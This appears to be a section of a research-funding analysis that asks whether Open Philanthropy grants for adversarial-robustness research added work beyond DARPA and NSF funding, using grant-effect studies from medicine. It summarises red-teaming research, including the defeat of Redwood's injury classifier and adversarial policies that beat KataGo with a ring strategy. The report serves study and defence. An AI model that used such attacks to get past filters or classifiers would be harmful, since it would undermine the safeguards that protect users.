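### A Maryland group funded through GARD

Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland is an example of a robustness laboratory supported by public money. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) credits GARD, three other DARPA programmes, the Air Force and the NSF with supporting Goldstein and a co-author. It names no safety funder. The university's announcements of the GARD project don't name one either, though this does not rule out safety money elsewhere in the group.

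The paper first appeared in October 2019, but HigherGov lists 12 December 2019 as the start of Maryland's GARD agreement. The authors may have added the acknowledgement of GARD in a later version, or the university may have let them spend money before the agreement began. Either way, much of the research must have been finished before GARD could have paid for it. An evaluator who credited GARD with the whole paper would make the same mistake as a foundation that claims credit for work already under way.

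Under GARD, a DARPA contract could support new questions as well as routine engineering. The group's project was called "Repelling Evasion and Poisoning Attacks: A Principled Way Forward", according to the University of Maryland's *Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*. The group planned to work on systems that detect copyright violations and bots that trade stocks. Goldstein said that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied the security of machine learning in these applications, in *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, published by the university's computing institute, UMIACS. The group also planned to prove mathematically that some attacks could not succeed, and to improve the theory of why models are vulnerable.

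However, the money supported a team of six professors, led by Goldstein and including one at George Mason University. The agreement averaged about $700,000 a year, so an equal split would have given each professor about $116,000, close to the $110,000 a year of a typical Open Philanthropy grant. At the overhead rates used earlier, about $77,000 of the DARPA share would have been left for research, compared with $100,000 of the philanthropic grant. The professors may not have split the money equally, but the comparison shows how a small foundation grant could matter to one professor even at a university with a large DARPA agreement.

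Some early-career researchers also received substantial public funding. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) acknowledges support from GARD, the NSF, the Army, the Navy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but from no safety funder. One of its two NSF awards came from the CAREER programme for new professors, and the Navy grant came from a similar programme for young investigators. The paper studies the trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with natural changes in data, which is close to the subject of Jia's philanthropic grant.

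So a young researcher could build a robustness laboratory on government money alone. But this example does not show how often public money would have been available to Xie or Jia, because papers with long funding lists come from researchers who won grants, and those who applied to the same programmes and failed are much harder to find.

### Papers without US government money

Safety organisations have also produced robustness papers with no apparent funding from the usual public sources. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) lists only Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, as its funder. Contractors spent many months labelling examples and writing text designed to make the model fail. A university laboratory might have struggled to pay for that much manual work from an ordinary grant sized to support a student.

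*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studied defences for KataGo, a program that plays Go. The nonprofit FAR.AI employed three of the five authors and paid them from its unrestricted funds. The fourth received money from IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, and from Quebec's public research fund. The fifth had a grant from Lightspeed, a private programme. None of the listed funding came from a US agency.

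These papers are better evidence of additionality than those from Madry's laboratory, because no DARPA or NSF award was in place that could have paid for them. But the researchers might have done similar work at a university or a company if the nonprofits had not hired them. The lists also name the organisation that paid the salaries rather than the donors who funded it. "Unrestricted funds" could come from one foundation or twenty, so the acknowledgements cannot show whether FAR.AI would have dropped the project if it had lost a particular donor.

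### Does overlap make a grant redundant?

The case that Open Philanthropy's funding was redundant is strongest for Madry's laboratory. The laboratory had years of NSF support, and DARPA had probably signed its contract before Open Philanthropy made its grant. The 2021 paper on patches addressed a problem that DARPA also cared about, so it might have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy's money.

The usual reply is that flexible money can pay for things a contract doesn't cover. A three-year grant could let a professor pursue an idea that didn't fit GARD's rules, or admit a student before DARPA had confirmed the next phase.

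If this happened often, some papers from Madry's laboratory would probably credit Open Philanthropy but not DARPA. The photo-protection paper credits the same DARPA contract as the patch paper, though it seemed a likely exception because it uses adversarial examples to protect photographs rather than to defend a classifier. Either the contract was broad enough to cover this work, or it paid for somebody's time on the project.

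The overlap may also be partly due to habit. The sentence crediting the DARPA contract is identical in the papers from 2020, 2021 and 2023, and a busy laboratory may attach the same list of current funders to everything it publishes. If so, DARPA may have contributed very little to the photo-protection project, and Open Philanthropy may have paid for most of it. The reverse is equally possible. University records of which award pays each person's salary would show how the costs were divided, but not whether DARPA would have covered Open Philanthropy's part if asked.

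The flexible-money argument is also weaker against the NSF than against DARPA, because the NSF gives researchers more freedom. It had supported both Madry's defences and Wagner's attacks. For an established professor, a convincing case for additionality would need to show that the NSF had rejected an idea, that the idea could not wait for NSF review, or that no award had room for a particular student. Showing only that an idea did not fit GARD would not be enough. Papers rarely include this information, and if a laboratory dropped an idea because no grant would cover it, its publications would contain no trace of it.

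The overlap makes it unlikely that Madry's whole grant paid for additional research, but it does not show that none of it did. The case for redundancy is weaker for the younger researchers, because most of their earlier funding was awarded to other people. Even so, public awards supported the 2022 trade-offs paper, so some of these researchers might have found government funding instead.

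## Projects whose question the safety funders chose

Additionality is more plausible when safety philanthropy funds work on a question that DARPA, the NSF and companies have little reason to study. Open Philanthropy tried to support such work by helping to pay for an NSF programme on safe AI and by giving nonprofits general support, which let their researchers choose the exact question. The main examples of this nonprofit work in robustness are Redwood Research's text filter and FAR.AI's work on Go programs, although Open Philanthropy's known general support for FAR.AI came too late for the first Go paper.

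### The NSF's programme on safe AI

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals on systems, such as self-driving cars, that use machine learning and have to stay safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. The NSF ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and planned to spend $20 million over fiscal 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million to pass on to the projects. The NSF supplied 75% of the money if the $20 million included this gift, and 80% if it did not.

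Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, state their assumptions about its surroundings, propose a way to measure its safety, and test that method rigorously. They could request up to $1.5 million, but had to include experiments on a real system if they requested more than $800,000. The NSF ruled out work that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

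Some of the NSF programme's wording reflects the concerns of safety funders. The NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, and suggested that some projects might need to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic. But the NSF alone chose which projects to fund. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read unsigned reviews, and their employees could not take part in any proposal. Any influence they had on the research therefore came mostly from helping to set the programme's goals.

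The NSF also stated that research on securing these systems "against adversaries is not in scope". It counted robustness as a form of safety, but meant robustness to rare events and unfamiliar conditions. It may have left out attackers because its cybersecurity programme already covered them. Open Philanthropy's $5 million equalled about three-quarters of its total known university grants for adversarial robustness, but it probably funded very little research on that subject, so adding it to those grants would be a mistake. The programme it supported is more useful as evidence of whether a safety funder can influence a public agency.

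NSF (2023) announced the first awards, worth a total of $10.9 million, to 11 projects on 31 October. The NSF's summaries do not describe the winners' earlier awards, but the topics give some idea of whether its ordinary programmes would have funded the projects.

Eight of the projects concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or the learning methods that control them. Researchers at Illinois and South Carolina, for example, proposed "Data-enabled Simplex", which built on Simplex, an older safety design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one misbehaves. Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to stress-test learned components of power systems. The NSF already had a programme on cyber-physical systems, meaning machines controlled by software, and both projects would have suited it.

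A ninth project, at Wisconsin, studied how to recognise data unlike a model's training data, a standard topic in machine learning. It would have suited the NSF's robust intelligence programme, which Potomac Officers Club, a trade group for government contractors, describes as exploring the power and limits of core algorithms.

The University of Virginia's project came closest to adversarial robustness. The researchers planned to search automatically for rare but realistic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then improve the software. This resembles adversarial training, with a testing tool in place of the attacker.

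The other two projects are more likely to be work that the NSF would otherwise have missed. Harvard proposed fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, and UCLA and Illinois proposed ways to check and enforce safety constraints on what AI systems generate. But these subjects were hardly obscure by then, because ChatGPT was almost a year old.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was also not the US government's first programme on the safety of machines with learned components. DARPA had announced one, Assured Autonomy, in 2017. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems may still have led researchers to think harder about the safety of a whole system.

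### Whether the gift moved the NSF's money

The argument for giving money to a public agency is that a small gift can influence how a much larger budget is spent. This is the leverage in the formula for a grant's effect. If the $20 million included Open Philanthropy's $5 million, the NSF contributed three dollars for each philanthropic dollar. But the NSF would have funded some of this research anyway through its ordinary programmes, and the gift's effect depends on how much.

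| Share the NSF would have funded anyway | Research added | Added per dollar of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $4.00 |
| Half | $10 million | $2.00 |
| Three-quarters | $5 million | $1.00 |
| Nine-tenths | $2 million | $0.40 |

If the winning projects would have received three-quarters of their funding without the gift, the gift would have added no more than its own value. Nine of the 11 projects (82%) suited existing programmes, but the NSF rejects most proposals, so some of the nine might not have been funded. If half of them would have won ordinary awards of the same size, the share funded anyway would be about 41%, and the gift would have added roughly $2.40 per dollar.

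This calculation assumes that the NSF would not have created the programme without Open Philanthropy. If it would have spent $15 million on the same programme anyway, the gift added at most $5 million. Neither organisation has published an account of who first proposed the partnership, which would be the best evidence on this point. The NSF's contribution also came out of money for other research, so not all of it was a gain.

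Giving through the NSF also had a cost, because the programme placed no special limit on overhead. At the 50% rate assumed earlier, $5 million leaves about $3.3 million for research, compared with $4.5 million under Coefficient Giving's 10% limit. The gift therefore had to attract at least $1.2 million of additional research to do as well as direct grants for the same work.

Open Philanthropy may also have hoped to influence other funders when it gave $309,441 to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The grant was for research on machine learning in safety-critical settings. Open Philanthropy's short announcement does not mention this aim.

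### Redwood's attempt at near-perfect reliability

Redwood Research asked whether adversarial training could make an AI system almost never fail in one particular way. Redwood was interested in situations where a single error could be catastrophic, while most robustness research tries to reduce the number of errors. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the project. The team also discussed it with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy.

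*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* used injury to a fictional character as a stand-in for catastrophe. One language model generated the next sentence of a story from the previous three. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced an injury.

The team trained the classifier on ordinary examples and then attacked it in three rounds. First, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team added the successful attacks to the training data.

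The average time contractors took to fool the classifier rose from 13 minutes for the original version to 26 for the final one when they used the tool, and from 20 to 44 when they didn't. But on ordinary text, both versions missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations. Both also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones, though this did little damage to the quality of the stories because the model writing them could try again.

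Four months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledged that the work had fallen "well short" of its aim. Using the tool, a staff member took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' habits.

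Redwood thought its own choices might explain the failure, such as updating the classifier too rarely and rewarding contractors for borderline examples rather than the worst ones, and it did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work. It also regretted that its first blog post had been too positive. This candour makes the project easier to evaluate than most, but the project produced neither a reliable filter nor good evidence that such a filter is impossible.

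The case for additionality is still fairly strong. Open Philanthropy made four grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million, more than all its known university grants for robustness combined. By July 2022, Redwood had also received nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another safety funder, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on Redwood. Open Philanthropy had provided about 88% of the two funders' combined total. Without Open Philanthropy's money, Redwood would probably have been much smaller, if it had existed at all.

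Redwood's method was less original than its goal. In its paper, Redwood named a 2019 project by Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook as the closest to its own approach. They had asked people to write messages that fooled a filter for offensive language, then trained the filter on those messages. In February 2022, three months before Redwood's paper, researchers at DeepMind had described using one language model to attack another. Companies had therefore already funded the basic method, in Facebook's case almost three years earlier. Redwood added the attack tool and the much stricter standard of reliability. None of the work it cites had quite the same goal, but Redwood's attempt left the question open, so being first matters little.

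General support also pays for whatever an organisation does next. Redwood moved away from this project and later became known for its research on control. Open Philanthropy gave it another $10.7 million over 18 months. A funder can reasonably count the later research as a benefit of the early grants if it also counts the later money as a cost, which brings the total to $20.1 million.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

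The Go research tested whether AI systems become robust once they are good enough at a task. If so, companies might solve much of the problem just by building more capable systems. Go is a favourable case for this idea because the best programs play far better than any human and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's response to any position but could not see its weights.

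The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, but the trick relied on the scoring rules used for computer Go. Human players would have removed the adversary's hopeless stones from the board and awarded KataGo the win.

The researchers blocked this trick and repeated the training. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million steps of search per move. The adversary otherwise played terribly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in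 more than 90% of games.

Training this adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $107,000, nearly as much as a typical Open Philanthropy robustness grant provides in a year. A university could have paid for it, but probably not from an ordinary grant that also had to support a student.

KataGo's developer began training the program against ring positions in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo. This led to the follow-up study, in which Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was the developer's continued training of KataGo on ring positions. The second trained an attacker and a defender in turn over nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

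| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training, by May 2024 | 65,536 steps | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 steps | 42% |
| The same, against a separately trained attacker | 512 steps | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 steps | 78% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the defender. All four of these attacks were versions of the ring strategy, even though people can easily learn to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues found that training against one fixed attack was effective and took little computing, but that new attacks kept working. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

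Research on image classifiers had already shown that defences often fail against new attacks. The Go studies showed that this can happen even when the system is far better than people at its task, which weakens the hope that more capable systems will also be more robust. But Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. These programs learn mostly by playing against themselves and may rarely see the strange positions an adversary creates.

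### Who paid for the Go work, and who else was close

The first Go paper names one outside funder, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center at the Broad Institute, which supported Tony Wang. The centre applies machine learning to biology, so its support was not safety philanthropy as defined here. Some of his co-authors worked at FAR.AI, whose donors the paper does not list.

Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records $625,000 in December 2022, a month after the first version of the paper. KataGo's developer was training against the ring attack by mid-December, so the grant probably didn't pay for finding it. Open Philanthropy also gave FAR.AI $645,750 for projects that Ethan Perez would mentor, but Perez is not an author of either Go paper. The link to the follow-up is stronger, because Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists $2.16 million over three years from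 April 2024, two months before the follow-up appeared, and mentions earlier support in July 2023. The unrestricted funds that paid for FAR.AI's share of the follow-up may have included this money.

Other groups were also testing Go programs. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* in the same month as the first Go paper, with funding from the NSF and the Army Research Laboratory. They added one or two pointless stones to positions from real games and looked for cases where this led the program to make an obvious mistake. With two added stones, they could make KataGo choose a losing move in 58% of a set of games, though KataGo was using far less search than in the hardest tests by Wang and colleagues.

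Lan and colleagues pointed out that Wang and colleagues' early-ending trick would not work under normal human scoring. Wang and colleagues replied that a real opponent cannot add stones to the board at will, and that an opponent who controlled KataGo's moves could find easier ways to win. The ring attack avoids both problems, since the adversary plays by the ordinary rules and does not need KataGo to stop early.

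DeepMind had a closer equivalent. *Approximate exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training a program to exploit a fixed opponent. A later version reports a successful attack on a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. This attack also exploited the scoring at the end of the game. Wang and colleagues describe the research as concurrent with theirs.

So safety funding probably didn't bring forward the discovery of the early-ending trick, and a company and the US government were already paying for closely related work. The funding more likely made a difference with the ring attack. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, people had used KataGo since 2019 without discovering it, and neither of the other two papers reports anything similar. But the researchers found the ring attack by running much the same training again after blocking the first trick, and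 DeepMind, which had a similar method and plenty of computing power, might have found it too. A reasonable guess is that the funding brought the discovery forward by one or two years, though it could have been much longer if DeepMind had lost interest in Go.

### A new question does not guarantee a useful answer

The case that safety funding added research is strongest for Redwood's project, but that project also had the weakest result. Funders that choose unusual questions may be paying for work that others had good reasons to avoid. The formula for added research does not capture this, because it gives a dollar spent on a failed filter the same weight as a dollar spent on a working one. Although few people's safety depends on Go, the Go studies produced a clearer answer, which KataGo's developer used to improve the program.

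A project can still be useful if it leads other people to better questions. Redwood planned to study simpler forms of "relaxed" adversarial training, and Tseng and colleagues suggested relaxed or latent adversarial training as a way to find attacks faster. Open Philanthropy gave $45,000 for a project on latent adversarial training led by Stephen Casper and later, as Coefficient Giving, supported the Oxford project on the same method. But these grants all came from the same funder, so they show that it stayed interested in the method and are little evidence that Redwood or FAR.AI persuaded anyone else to pay for it.

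Working through the NSF did not solve this problem for long, even though a government programme can continue after a gift has run out. The programme's rules limited it to fiscal 2023 and 2024, and the second and final deadline for proposals was in January 2024. Its web page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now labelled "Archived".

The individual projects have lasted longer. Grant Engine, a commercial grant-search site, lists an award of up to $400,000 that credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy and runs until July 2027. A three-year award from the second round would end at about that time, and a four-year award from the first might too. An NSF official spoke of "fantastic proposals" for the programme, and the original plan included another $10 million for fiscal 2024.

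AI Forge is closer to what safety funders wanted than Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was, since it includes adversarial robustness. If Open Philanthropy's gift helped bring it about, the leverage could be far larger than the original $15 million. But officials had many other reasons to worry about AI by then, so the fact that the $5 million gift came two years earlier is by itself weak evidence that it contributed.

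## What studies of research grants in other fields have found

No controlled study of adversarial robustness grants seems to exist, and safety funders have made too few of these grants to compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed. If robustness researchers publish an average of 14 papers in five years, with a standard deviation of 10, a study of 15 winners and 15 near-misses would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if each grant added about ten papers. Detecting one extra paper per grant would require roughly 1,570 researchers in each group.

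Most of the better evidence comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes thousands of grants a year and keeps records of the proposals it rejects.

### Effects on research output

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren's 2011 study of NIH grants comes closest to the comparison that robustness funders would need. It covers applications for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers score each proposal, and the NIH mostly funds those that score better than a cut-off. Proposals just on either side of the cut-off are similar in quality, so later differences between their applicants are probably due to the money. The NIH sometimes funds proposals out of order, so Jacob and Lefgren used the cut-off to predict who would get a grant instead of comparing winners with losers.

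"The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity" (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) found that an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, a rise of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that rejected applicants find other money. If so, much of the research an NIH grant pays for would have happened without it.

But the result would look the same if rejected applicants found no other funding and money had little effect on how much they published. Separating the two explanations requires knowing how many fewer papers researchers publish when nothing replaces the grant.

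| Papers lost over five years if nothing replaced the grant | Share of the loss that other money must have made up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |

Every row is consistent with a measured effect of one paper. Jacob and Lefgren could not see all the other funding applicants received, so their study cannot show which row is closest to the truth.

A rejected applicant who wins an NSF award instead probably takes it from another laboratory, and a comparison of winners and losers does not detect that effect. Even the bottom row therefore would not mean that 90% of the grant was wasted.

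A comparison based on the grant holder's own papers can also miss work by the rest of the laboratory. In *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022) matched records of everyone employed on research projects with their publications. When funding rose, laboratories took on more people, and research and other staff grew by a larger percentage than faculty. According to Ohio State News' *federal research funding has positive ripple effects*, the largest increase in papers came from studies not directly related to the grant, and the principal investigator was often not a co-author.

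This suggests that Jacob and Lefgren's estimate is too low as a measure of total research, but it is less encouraging for a funder that cares about one subject. A student hired with a robustness grant may write some papers on robustness and others with a colleague who studies something else. The grant would then add more research than the professor's publication list suggests, but a smaller share of it would be about robustness.

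The effect may be larger for early-career researchers. In a companion study, Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship also led to about one extra publication over five years. Because young researchers publish less, this was a 20% increase. This fits the presumption that, per dollar, grants to early-career robustness researchers were more likely to add research than grants to established professors.

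In Britain, by contrast, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* finds that early-career medical awards had no significant effect on the number of papers or citations. It compares successful and unsuccessful applicants, giving more weight to those who resembled the other group when they applied. The estimates for papers and citations per year are both close to zero, with fairly small uncertainty of roughly 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. This method can adjust only for differences that appear in the data, but if the selection panel picked the more promising applicants, that would normally make the awards look more effective than they were.

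The British awards had a large effect on later research income. Winners' total annual income from research grants was about 0.6 standard deviations higher, and the income they held as principal investigators was about 1.2 standard deviations higher. An early award may therefore help a researcher build a laboratory even if it doesn't lead to more papers. However, if other funders had fixed budgets, the winners' extra income was money that other researchers would have received. Similarly, five robustness researchers could win NSF awards after a philanthropic grant without the NSF spending any more on robustness.

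Studies in other countries using methods like Jacob and Lefgren's have had mixed results. In 2012 Benavente and colleagues found that grants from Chile's national science fund increased the number of publications but not their quality. A 2013 study of a Dutch foundation for application-oriented research found no effects. The small effect in the United States is therefore not unique to the NIH, though none of these programmes resembles a foundation that approaches a few researchers it already admires.

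### The price of a change of subject

A grant can also matter by changing what a scientist works on, even if total output stays the same. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. The NIH funds most research through open competitions, in which scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets money aside for calls on particular subjects. Myers looked at which scientists applied to 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009.

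Myers measured how far a call was from a scientist's earlier work by using software that compares the wording of documents. The software treats two documents as similar if they often use the same terms, and it gives rare terms more weight. Myers also accounted for the money on offer and the likely number of competitors in the model, since a call offering more money attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning.

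Scientists strongly preferred funding calls close to their existing work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted applicants but mattered much less. The NIH would have to offer four times as much expected funding to make a scientist indifferent to a one-standard-deviation change of direction.

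One standard deviation is a modest move. Myers gives the example of a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, while an average one would test a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, also in monkeys. These two options differ by about one standard deviation. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier draft, which put the price of such a move at an extra $1 million a year. A fourfold rise that adds $1 million implies a starting point of about $333,000 a year.

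If the same ratio applied to robustness, a professor who could expect $110,000 a year for familiar work would want $440,000 a year to take a similar step away from it. Only Open Philanthropy's grant to MIT paid that much, and it went to a laboratory that had worked on robustness for years. A typical grant was probably too small to pull an established professor out of another field. This is consistent with the publication record, which shows that most grantees had already chosen to study robustness.

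However, the fourfold figure refers to *expected* funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A professor whose $330,000 proposal has a one-in-four chance of success has expected funding of $82,500. A foundation that offers the same professor a near-certain $330,000 roughly quadruples that amount without making a larger grant. Open Philanthropy sometimes invited researchers to describe their plans before making a grant, so it may have had more influence per dollar than an agency running an open competition. It would have lost some of this advantage once it issued a public call and rejected most of the proposals.

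The NIH's reasons for issuing calls may also have affected the estimate. Myers reports that staff often used calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, including risky or neglected areas. Scientists may have avoided some of these areas because they were unattractive, not just unfamiliar. In that case, an equally large move to an attractive subject would cost less than estimated. Congress also pressed for research on particular diseases, and this may have favoured topics with good scientific prospects, which would lower the estimate.

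Equipment is another reason to expect that getting researchers to change topics costs less in machine learning. In biomedicine a single instrument often costs more than $100,000, while a robustness group can use the same graphics cards to study speech recognition. A professor's expertise, reputation and unfinished projects are harder to transfer to a new topic. Students give up much less when they switch, because they have not yet specialised. Myers studied scientists who already had publication records, so the fourfold figure is weak evidence of what it costs to interest a first-year doctoral student in robustness.

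Redirecting scientists may still be worthwhile even if it is expensive. In the published version, Myers finds that more productive scientists applied to the targeted calls, which may more than make up for the extra cost. In the earlier draft, Myers had concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. For a safety funder, the comparison would also depend on how much more it values robustness than what those scientists would otherwise have studied.

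### The value of freedom

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso's 2011 study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American medical charity, is the best-known evidence that flexible funding can change what scientists do. The institute appoints scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants had shorter review cycles, more closely defined projects and less forgiving renewal policies.

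Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the institute's scientists, and compared each group's work before and after the appointments. After their appointments, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also moved into newer topics and had more failures, meaning papers that received fewer citations than any of their earlier ones.

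If scientists took more risks, we would expect both successes and failures to rise, as they did. This also fits the view of Delaney and colleagues, who argue in their review of safety research at companies that funders should often support projects that will probably fail but could have very large benefits. Predicting which research will succeed is difficult, so a funder that rejects every likely failure will also reject some of the most valuable work.

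But the study does not separate the effect of freedom from the effects of everything else the institute provided, including generous support and great prestige. The institute's selectors may also have recognised promise that the prizes did not capture. Matching on earlier publications cannot correct for this if they chose people who were about to do their best work.

The study also does not measure additionality, because both groups already had funding. It compares a very flexible funder with a less flexible one. If the institute had appointed nobody, most of its scientists would probably have kept working with NIH money, though on different terms. The result is evidence that changing a grant's terms can improve research, even if the work would have gone ahead anyway.

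Open Philanthropy's robustness grants were also flexible, but most paid for only about one student. A professor whose flexible grant covers a small part of a laboratory still has to handle reporting and renewals for the rest of its funding.

A survey experiment suggests that small changes in a grant's terms have small effects. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes how US professors responded to hypothetical grants whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made professors with tenure (a permanent job) more willing to take risks, but not those without it. Both larger and longer grants made professors prioritize speed less. These effects were small, and professors cared much more about the amount of money than how long it would last.

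Respondents had to choose two research strategies from a list, so the results measure a shift in priorities rather than a change in total output. Professors may also behave differently when the money is real. Still, the finding about tenure casts some doubt on the idea that three-year grants would make new robustness professors bolder. Untenured professors need publications soon, whatever their funder allows. A longer grant could help them do more research by guaranteeing a student's stipend, but that wouldn't make the research riskier.

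### Displacement and leverage between funders

Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, looked for displacement and leverage in annual spending reports from American universities. Their data cover 3,460 combinations of university and field, such as computer science at one university, from 2010 to 2014.

One paper found that when federal funding rose by 1%, funding from companies rose by 0.468%, funding from nonprofits by 0.411% and funding from state and local governments by 0.217%. This suggests that federal funding attracts other funding rather than displacing it. But because federal funding is so much larger than the other sources, these percentages can make the effect seem larger than it is in the paper's dollar examples.

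| Fields | Extra federal money | Extra money from others | Extra per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences at public universities | $224,000 | $21,700 from companies and nonprofits | $0.10 |
| Life sciences at private universities | $433,000 | $35,000 from nonprofits | $0.08 |
| Engineering, high-spending departments | $150,000 | $9,500 from state and local governments | $0.06 |
| Engineering, other departments | $18,000 | $1,400 from companies | $0.08 |

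Each row includes only the sources for which the result held up in several versions of the analysis. Lanahan and colleagues cite two larger estimates from other researchers. Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood estimated that each federal dollar for academic life sciences attracts $0.26 of non-federal money, and Diamond had earlier estimated that each dollar of federal spending on basic research brings $0.62 from industry. The studies used different methods, and Lanahan and colleagues found that results also depend on the period and the observations in the sample.

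For mathematics and computer science as a whole, they found no reliable effect from any of the three sources. But among the departments that spent most on research, a 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a 1.212% rise in company funding and a 1.060% rise in nonprofit funding. The paper describes this as "over a 1:1 return on federal funding", which is true of percentages but not of dollars. Federal money made up 74% of research spending in these subjects and the universities' own money 16%, leaving about 10% from all other sources. Even if companies provided all of that 10%, a 1.212% rise would be worth only about $0.16 per additional federal dollar, assuming the top departments had the same mix of funders.

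The way the study identified top departments may have inflated their results. A department counted as high-spending if it reached the top quarter in any one of the five years. Some departments could have qualified because several funders happened to increase their support at once, which is the pattern the study was meant to detect.

It is also hard to tell whether one funder's grants cause others to give, because a department that hires a star professor will attract more money from every funder, even if none of them pays attention to the others. Lanahan and colleagues tried to address this by studying changes within each department and using its earlier funding to predict its current funding. Their method failed a standard check on whether the earlier funding was suitable for this purpose, although they note that the check is unreliable with as many predictors as they used. They do not claim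 to have shown causation.

The treatment of zeros is another weakness. Departments had no nonprofit money in 30% of the observations and no company money in 33%. The analysis uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers replaced each 0 with 1. A department's first gift of $10,000 then counts as an enormous percentage increase, and a few such gifts may have strongly influenced the result.

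Cause and effect are also hard to separate in robustness research. DARPA, the NSF, companies and Open Philanthropy all increased their support after the subject became popular, so their spending would have risen together even if none of them had influenced the others.

Safety funders also need to know the reverse, how private giving affects funding from other sources. Lanahan and colleagues partly address this, finding that a 1% rise in nonprofit funding was associated with a 0.031% rise in company funding and a 0.036% rise in state and local funding. Across all subjects, each of these three sources provided between 5% and 6% of university research money, so a 1% rise in any of them is about the same number of dollars. An extra nonprofit dollar was therefore associated with roughly $0.07 from the other two sources combined, or about $22,000 for a $330,000 grant.

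The study did not estimate how nonprofit money affects federal funding. That effect is the larger concern because federal agencies supply most of the money for academic computer science. If a philanthropic grant leads a professor to drop an NSF proposal, the lost federal money could easily outweigh $22,000 of leverage elsewhere.

Philanthropic donors tend to fund the same grantees again. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) uses tax records of 926,124 grants among American nonprofits that fund or carry out research. Relationships between philanthropic funders and the institutions they support become more entrenched over time, whereas federal grants usually last for a fixed term. Open Philanthropy's renewed support for Percy Liang, Redwood and FAR.AI fits this pattern. A funder should not count its own later grants as leverage, and a grantee who can rely on renewals has less reason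 to look for money elsewhere.

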